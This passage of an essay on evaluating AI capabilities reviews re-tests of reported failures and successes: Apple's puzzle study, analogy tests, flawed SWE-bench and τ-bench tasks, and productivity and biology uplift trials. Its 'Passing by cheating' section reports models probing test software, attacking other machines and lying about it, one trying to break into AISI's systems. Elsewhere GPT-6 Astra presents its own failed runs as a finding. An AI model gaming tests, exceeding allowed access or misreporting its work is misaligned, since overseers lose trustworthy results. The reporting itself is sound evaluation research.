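Failure-finding fits the deployment-specific version of the definition much better. Under that version, the tester fixes what the developer controls and varies only what users would vary. An airline's customers write in their own words, so an agent that works only with carefully written requests can't do the airline's job, even if the model inside it has the general ability. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a model "can" handle refunds because one is judging the model in good conditions and the other is judging the product as customers will use it.

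### How a capable model can fail

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. An auxiliary factor is something other than a lack of the tested ability that makes a system fail the test. They describe three kinds that affect language models.

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Answering the question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about language. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models from the GPT-3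 period. Reading the probabilities generally gave results that were as good or better, so a wrong answer to the explicit question doesn't prove that a model is insensitive to grammar. Outsiders often can't make this check on commercial models, because many developers restrict access to the probabilities.

A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing a model can do before it answers. Token budgets are the most familiar example, but the limit can also apply to processing that produces no text. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can do extra rounds of this kind of processing. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds its preferred answer was "jars", and after more rounds it was "glow sticks".

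Mechanistic interference happens when a model has learned a good method but another process gets in the way. Researchers have seen this in small networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A network can develop a general method while it still has memorised answers from earlier in training. Those answers keep its scores on new problems low until further training removes them.

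The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how people judge success. It is the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from a human, its method can't be general. Millière and Rathkopf think the test should be whether the method is general. A method that works on any sum counts as competence at addition, however strange it looks to us, but a huge table of memorised sums doesn't, because it is no help with a sum outside the table.

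Mitchell's group found that when a text version of the puzzles used a number for each colour, a model sometimes found an unintended rule about the numbers rather than about shapes or positions. It would be chauvinism to reject such a rule only because no human would think of it. But a tester could assign different numbers to the colours and see whether the model still solved the puzzle. If it didn't, the rule wasn't general. Defending an unfamiliar method therefore takes the same kind of varied testing that people use to find failures.

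### Can evaluators excuse any failure?

Someone determined to believe in a model can therefore explain away every bad result. They can blame the prompt first, then too small a budget, then the wrong scaffold. The definition requires only that *some* suitable conditions exist, and no number of failed tests can rule out conditions that nobody has tried. If no result could ever count against an ability, claiming that a model has it would tell us very little. A determined sceptic can similarly explain away any success by saying it might be due to memorisation or a shortcut that nobody has found yet.

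One reply is that evaluators can test a specific excuse for a failure. If a small budget caused the failure, a larger budget should help. Firestone gives cases where researchers removed the suspected obstacle and the failure remained. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

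Firestone's AI example is a study in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when classifying two shapes as the same or different. He considers whether limits on human eyesight, the choice of answers or a task designed around people could explain the gap between the networks and people, and rejects all three. People learned to solve one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. Firestone grants that a more accommodating test might still show that the networks can do the task, but each obstacle researchers rule out makes this less likely.

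Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability explains the failure better than anything else. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the failure comes more from how they receive the text than from poor reasoning. The same standard also counts against unsupported excuses. If a model still fails with good prompts, large budgets and several scaffolds, lack of ability becomes the best explanation, even though nobody has proved it.

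Millière and Rathkopf also limit which extra demands can excuse a failure. The demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability. Poor subtraction can't excuse a model's failure at long division, because subtraction is part of long division. Other cases are harder to settle. In a dispute over letter puzzles, one side argued that the models had failed because they counted badly, and that counting was not part of the reasoning under test.

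Researchers often disagree about which features are essential to an ability and which merely accompany it in humans. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. Evaluators can't remove that disagreement, but they can decide before they see the results which excuses they will accept. Harding and Sharadin likewise say that the test for trying should be registered in advance.

Researchers can also look inside the model, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal record of the board,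 the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the record to make its predictions.

That last step matters because a network can contain information that plays no part in its behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, similarly counts an internal state as a representation when the system uses its information to produce behaviour that persists when conditions change slightly. But van Duijn and colleagues report that evidence of this kind is scarce. Most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks, and there is hardly any for agents.

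The objection does succeed against claims that set no limits on elicitation. Nobody can rule out that some clever prompt would get a model to design a working exploit. But evaluators can test whether a skilled person with a month and $10,000 could get the model to do it, and a failure would be informative. Greenblatt and colleagues set a limit of this kind by counting only reasonable prompts.

### Three ways of needing help

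Suppose a model can work out the interest on a loan, but only with a calculator. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the calculator is a background condition. If the model reliably chooses the right calculation and enters the right numbers, it can solve loan problems when it has a calculator. This doesn't show that it can do the arithmetic by itself. For Millière and Rathkopf, arithmetic is an auxiliary demand if the test measures understanding of loans, but not if it measures calculation.

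One could also credit the ability to the model and calculator together. Van Duijn and colleagues compare an agent's tools to a notebook that a person constantly consults, which some philosophers count as part of the person's thinking. A bank mainly needs to know whether the model will always have the calculator.

Suppose instead that the model succeeds on only one phrasing of the question in ten. Two parts of Harding and Sharadin's account then support different conclusions. The definition needs only one set of conditions, and the successful phrasing could be one. But rewording the question shouldn't affect the answer, so the model seems to fail the test for trying. They resolve this by considering only the changes that the model would meet in use. The model can do the job if the bank's software always inserts the customer's figures into the successful template, but not if customers type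 their own questions.

Under Millière and Rathkopf's framework, a tester would look at the other nine phrasings. If they all use a technical term that the model misreads, the term may be an auxiliary demand, and explaining it should restore the model's performance. The successful phrasing may also give away the method. The tester can check both possibilities by adding the explanation to the nine failed versions, removing any hint from the successful one, and trying all ten on new loans.

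In the last case, the model gets the interest right only when someone tells it whether each answer is correct. This could be the Clever Hans problem. With the 999 answers that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, a program could find any whole number of dollars up to 999 by counting upwards until the tester said yes. Its final answer would pass Harding and Sharadin's simple test for trying, since it would change with the size of the loan but not with the wording of the question. To detect this, the tester has to change the feedback, as Pfungst did when he used questioners who didn't know the answer. If the tester says yes to a wrong number and the program stops there, its answer depended on the feedback rather than the loan.

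A different model, told that its answer is wrong, might recheck its working and find a mistake. The feedback would then have prompted more processing, which suggests a computational bottleneck. To separate the two explanations, the tester can ask for a second attempt every time, without saying whether the first was right. If the model improves just as much, it needed the extra work and not the feedback. By that standard, the gains from larger budgets that McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath came almost entirely from the extra work, while part of the resubmission gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from the feedback.

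## Which failures disappeared when the test was corrected?

Critics have rerun the tests behind several well-known failures with the suspected obstacle removed. Part of the failure usually disappeared, and what remained was narrower than originally claimed.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, break down completely once a puzzle is hard enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that become harder as the tester adds pieces. Most of the argument since then has been about three of them:

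- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles it.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row that has one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

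The models had no tools and had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point their reasoning also got shorter, although they had most of their 64,000-token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

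### Impossible crossings

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Apple's boat held three people, so no more than five pairs could cross, but Apple tested larger groups and marked every attempt as a failure. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves these puzzles out, though it explains the change as a shift in "puzzle dynamics".

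Shojaee and colleagues replied that most of their models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a fair test because the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Soon afterwards, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the same prompts but only solvable puzzles, with ten runs of each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people. Correcting the puzzles therefore removed the zeros at six pairs and above, but the improvement at three pairs came from using a different model.

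Gemini also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easy despite the large number, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which is the largest group that a boat of that size can get across. The number of pieces in a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

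### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen also blamed the failures on the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, however, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and he concedes that most models failed before reaching nine. An earlier version of his reply mistakenly assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step, and so put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. He now thinks that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have, and he cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

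If output limits were the main cause, the lists of moves would be correct up to the point where they stopped. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Output limits can't explain these early errors, though they may explain failures on much larger puzzles.

Another of Lawsen's objections has held up better. He asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) then gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models a Python interpreter. All four solved 13 disks in five runs out of five with the interpreter, whereas none ever solved nine disks without it.

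Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a standard beginner's exercise, so the models may have remembered it. The same four models never solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each colour, even with Python. Tools removed the failure where the model knew what program to write.

### Collapse or small errors?

The meaning of a sudden drop in accuracy on long puzzles is also in dispute. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model that really reasons would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that it relies on pattern matching. But small errors can also produce a sudden collapse.

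Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slight inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text add up until they push it to a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Since each extra disk doubles the length of a Hanoi solution, two more disks could take a model from near-certain success to frequent failure without any change in how it works.

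Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of repetitive task with two Gemini models and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well, deviated from some, and failed completely in one case. They found that a simpler formula, which assumes the same independent chance of error at every step, did not fit. Apple's results are also evidence against it. An error rate that puts the first mistake at around move 40 would introduce a mistake into about half of all 31-move solutions, but Claude got nearly all of those right. Claude seems to have made each move less reliably in longer puzzles.

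If so, starting afresh at every move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Each call to the model covered a single move and included only the overall strategy and the current position. The software then took a vote among several answers. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake.

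Breaking Hanoi into steps did not help in two other studies. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in software that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops.

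These results are easier to reconcile than they look. Su and colleagues kept the full history of moves in the prompt and ran each puzzle only once. Neither team used voting, and without it a 2% chance of error per move would make more than 99% of 255-move solutions fail. Meyerson and colleagues showed that a model can choose the next move correctly almost every time, and the software around it supplied the reliability it lacked.

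### What is left of the collapse

Checker Jumping is a harder case, because voting works only if the model's mistakes vary. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found that models repeat the same mistake at a few particular moves, so the wrong answer wins the vote. Its method accepts a move if all the samples agree. If they don't, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the software takes a vote among those results.

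Using this method, with the solution strategy in its prompt and no tools, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour (323 moves) in 80% of runs. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four of each colour (24 moves). Voting on single moves never solved the puzzle with 17 of each colour. The successful method used about 43 million tokens per solution, a lot for a puzzle that a short program could solve.

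In most of the remaining errors, the model chose a legal move but miscopied the board, writing one checker too many or too few in a long row of identical checkers. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the Hanoi disks already are, but they had not tried it. If numbering prevented the errors, the failure would clearly be due to an auxiliary factor.

Newer models working without tools still do much better on some puzzles than on others. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, each with several levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro collapsed there, yet it solved logic problems at all six levels and stayed stable on River Crossing. But the team did not raise the token budget for harder levels, and it counted a run as a "collapse" if the model produced no complete answer within the budget. Some of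 these collapses may therefore have happened because the model ran out of tokens, which is the problem Lawsen wrongly suspected in Apple's smaller puzzles.

Apple's broad claim that reasoning models hit a fundamental barrier has not held up well. The models of 2025 did have trouble carrying out a long, exact procedure in a single answer, and some still did in early 2026. This matters when a model has to copy a thousand rows of data by itself, but much less when an agent can write a program to do the copying.

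### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, which uses strings of letters, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and must change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m.

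Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that GPT-3 had seen many similar strings in training. They kept the rules of the problems but shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order in the prompt. Suppose the order begins h q d m t b r. If h q d changes to h q m, then m t b should change to m t r. People did about as well as before, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

Webb and his co-authors replied that the shuffled version also tests counting. People know the ordinary alphabet by heart, but in a new one the solver may have to count to find each letter's position, and language models of that period counted badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which could do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. Since the model still had to find the rule itself, they concluded that it could reason by analogy.

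Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated this by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one in the new order, and the models mostly answered correctly. But naming a neighbour is easier than keeping track of several positions while looking for a rule, so counting may still have been the obstacle. A later result of theirs is harder to attribute to counting. The GPT models also got worse on one of two altered versions of problems that use grids of digits with one entry missing, and those problems involve no shuffled alphabet.

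Difficulty with counting probably explains much of the original drop in performance, but not all of the fragility that Lewis and Mitchell found. The models tested are now outdated.

### Nested sentences and untrained models

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models choose the right form of a verb inside a nested clause, such as "holds" in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The verb has to agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" stands right before it. The models were nearly perfect on simpler sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are rusty", but adding a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" pushed their accuracy below chance. People also found these sentences hard but did better than the models.

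However, the people had received instructions and a lot of practice, while the models saw each sentence with no preparation. Lampinen (2024) made the conditions more alike by adding a few example sentences to the prompt, still much less preparation than the people had. A larger model then outperformed the people, even when its sentences were more deeply nested than theirs.

Lampinen also checked the earliest trials in the original human data and found that people may have done no better than chance at first on the hardest sentences. The original result still shows that those early models did badly without preparation, but it no longer shows a difference between models and people. Lampinen's comparison was also mismatched, because the model that outperformed people was larger than the ones that had failed. The effect of the examples is clearer than the effect of size, because only the prompt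 changed between runs of the same model.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Removing the 24 faulty tasks from the 50 in τ-bench's airline part changed some of the Princeton study's reliability scores and not others.

A hypothetical agent shows how this can happen. It succeeds in four of five runs on every valid task, or three of five when the task is reworded, and always states 80% confidence. Every run on a faulty task counts as a failure, whatever the agent does.

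| Score | All 50 tasks | The 26 valid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 38 points | none |
| Outcome consistency | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The faulty tasks make the agent look much less accurate and badly overconfident. They also make it look more consistent than it is, because failing the same task every time counts as consistent. Robustness stays the same because it is a ratio, and the faulty tasks lower its numerator and denominator by the same proportion. Real errors are less uniform, and a wrong answer key can also pass an agent that did the wrong thing.

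Correcting a test can therefore reveal a weakness as well as remove an apparent one. Real failures also remained after the correction, and even GPT-5.5, the most accurate model on the valid tasks, failed about one run in five.

### What to check before counting a failure

Evaluators should first confirm that every item has a solution and that the answer key is right. A computer can do this almost instantly for River Crossing, because six pairs and a boat can be arranged in only 8,192 ways. For customer-service tasks, a person has to read the key, ideally starting with the tasks that every model fails.

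The failure should also persist when the tester raises the token limit. The position of the first mistake is useful evidence, because running out of tokens at the end of a long answer can't cause a wrong move early in it.

If users would have a tool, the model should have it in the test. Apple's researchers left tools out on purpose and compared their puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. This is a fair way to study unaided reasoning, but the result is weak evidence of what an agent with a command line can do. Running the test with and without tools takes little extra work and shows how much of the failure depends on the missing tool.

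To show that models do worse than people, a study has to test people under the same conditions, with similar instructions, practice and aids. Apple's study didn't test people on its puzzles. Many people would probably make at least one mistake if they had to list 255 Tower of Hanoi moves without disks or paper.

Finally, the tester should repeat the test on a current model. Pushkin and Abbé tested GPT-5.2 and Utsho and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, but OpenAI and Google have since released better models.

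Replies to a reported failure need the same checks. Song, Yue and Zhang's best model, using Python, solved River Crossing with seven, nine, 11 and 13 pairs in four of five runs. They say they kept Apple's boat size, which would make all those puzzles impossible. Either their boat was larger than Apple's, or their marking program accepted illegal crossings.

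## Which successes shrank when the test was made stricter?

A grading program that accepts impossible river crossings makes a model look better than it is, so high scores need checking as much as low ones. Researchers have regraded some well-known successes by hand, looked for leaked answers and cheating, and measured whether people get more done with the models. Many of the successes shrank, although several of these checks covered models that are now over a year old.

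### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks give a model a problem that somebody has already fixed in an open-source project, then run automatic tests on the result. In a real project, a change also needs approval from a maintainer, who decides what to merge (accept into the shared code). Maintainers care about things the tests don't check, such as documentation and whether the next programmer will understand the code.

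METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with review by hand on 18 tasks that had taken developers on two large projects an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR roughly estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix one of these four, a third of the time the whole task had taken.

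Fifteen solutions is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. A larger comparison by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

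The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed those tests. They objected to the style of some patches, but others broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

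METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. The patches also came from older Epoch AI runs. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold and token limits, and the acceptance rate might have risen too. The newest model in the comparison came out in September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

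### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the new version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two flaws, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

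Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

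Contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training, makes scores too high. The benchmark's problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

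A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left less than three points for real improvement. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

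OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If so, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Others have tests so strict that a model may need luck, memory or repeated guesses to pass. That could explain part of the gain from resubmission that McFadyen and colleagues measured on this benchmark.

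### Would anyone accept the work?

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the model's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

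Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October version, for which more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the other criteria earn partial credit. This version has 43% more blocking criteria than earlier ones, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the description reports a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should find and fix both.

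The table shows five of the eight models that Cognition compared.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

These models scored within about ten points of each other on the old version but are 28 points apart on the new one. The tasks also became larger when the grading became stricter, so the table can't show how much of each drop comes from the grading.

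*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

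In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark results. This is good evidence that even the newest models' benchmark scores overstate how much of a job they can take over. However, Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready.

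### Can grading be too strict?

OpenAI's audits found that strict graders often mark models down for things the task never mentioned. Human work also fails strict grading. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their projects had merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, and Cognition reports that its reviewers frequently found cases that the original changes had overlooked. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that a model is less than half as good as a competent programmer.

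Still, a task description can't state everything, and no employer should have to write "don't break the other features". A reasonable rule is to require only what a competent newcomer could work out from the description and the surrounding code. Under this rule, it is fair to expect a model to fix the second copy of a bug, but not to guess the name "get_annotation".

The missing documentation in METR's 2025 comparison is harder to judge. The agent could see how the projects documented their code, but a one-line reminder might have been enough to fix this. An evaluator should include that reminder when measuring what the model can do, but not when measuring what a hurried user would get.

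### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is outside the task's scope or against the rules. In AISI's cyber tests, the model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. Hacking the target is allowed, but models also searched the internet for solutions, attacked other machines, and probed the test software for the answer.

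AISI counted these attempts with a second language model, which read the full record of each run and flagged rule-breaking. Researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It can still miss some cases, so its counts are lower bounds. Every model in the analysis, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol (all from 2026), tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted it to. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how a developer trains its models.

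A count of cheating attempts doesn't measure how much cheating inflates published scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. But cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the 2025 coding comparison METR had to throw out several runs because the agent had found the original human fix online.

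Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up a task with no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. If it had succeeded, its pass would have been strong evidence of hacking ability but no evidence that it could do the assigned task.

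### Developers with and without AI

Even good, honest work from a model may not save its users time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

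The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The slowdown was surprising because METR had measured a 50% time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's 2025 coding comparison helps to explain it. On 18 tasks from the same group of projects as the slowdown study, the agent often got the main function right, but a person still had to do the rest. People who know a project well may also gain less from AI than newcomers.

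From August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. The results are also unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing so. METR thinks the trial probably missed some of the tasks where AI helped most, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

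A pilot study from later in 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, also suggests a speed-up. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The study covers only one task and doesn't compare AI with no AI, but it shows how quickly a result from early 2025 can go out of date.

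The other piece, by METR researcher Kwa (2026), starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The slowdown has very probably turned into a speed-up of uncertain size.

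Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity but that the gains did not fully carry over into software output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. One would expect both results if many patches that pass their tests are not ready to merge.

### Novices in a laboratory

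In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) cites this result to explain why a trial was needed, because nobody knew whether a model with such scores would help a beginner do real laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half had only ordinary internet access. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

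Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The partial results were more favourable to the models. People with access to models did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more of them got that far than people without models. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. It chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than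 the main result.

Exam questions don't test manual skill or whether a model can help a beginner who may not know what to ask. About 40% of the participants with models, for example, never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also gave wrong information on some tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer benefits on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, where novices with models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. This suggests that much of the benefit is lost when the work moves from a computer to a laboratory.

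People who do elicitation can object that the trial measured the models and their users together. METR agrees that participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. If so, the trial would underestimate what a practised user could do.

A more serious problem is how long trials take. A team of four worked on this one for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its results describe the models of mid-2025 and can't show what novices could do with those of late 2026. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick benchmarks that developers can run on every new model. Even an out-of-date trial would then show how far to trust a high benchmark score, at least until models or their users change a great deal.

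### What to check before believing a success

The people who would have to use the work should review a sample of the model's successes mixed with human work, without knowing which is which. The human work shows how much they would reject anyway. The sample has to be fairly large. By the rule of three, even if reviewers accept all 60 successes in a sample, up to 5% of the rest could be unacceptable.

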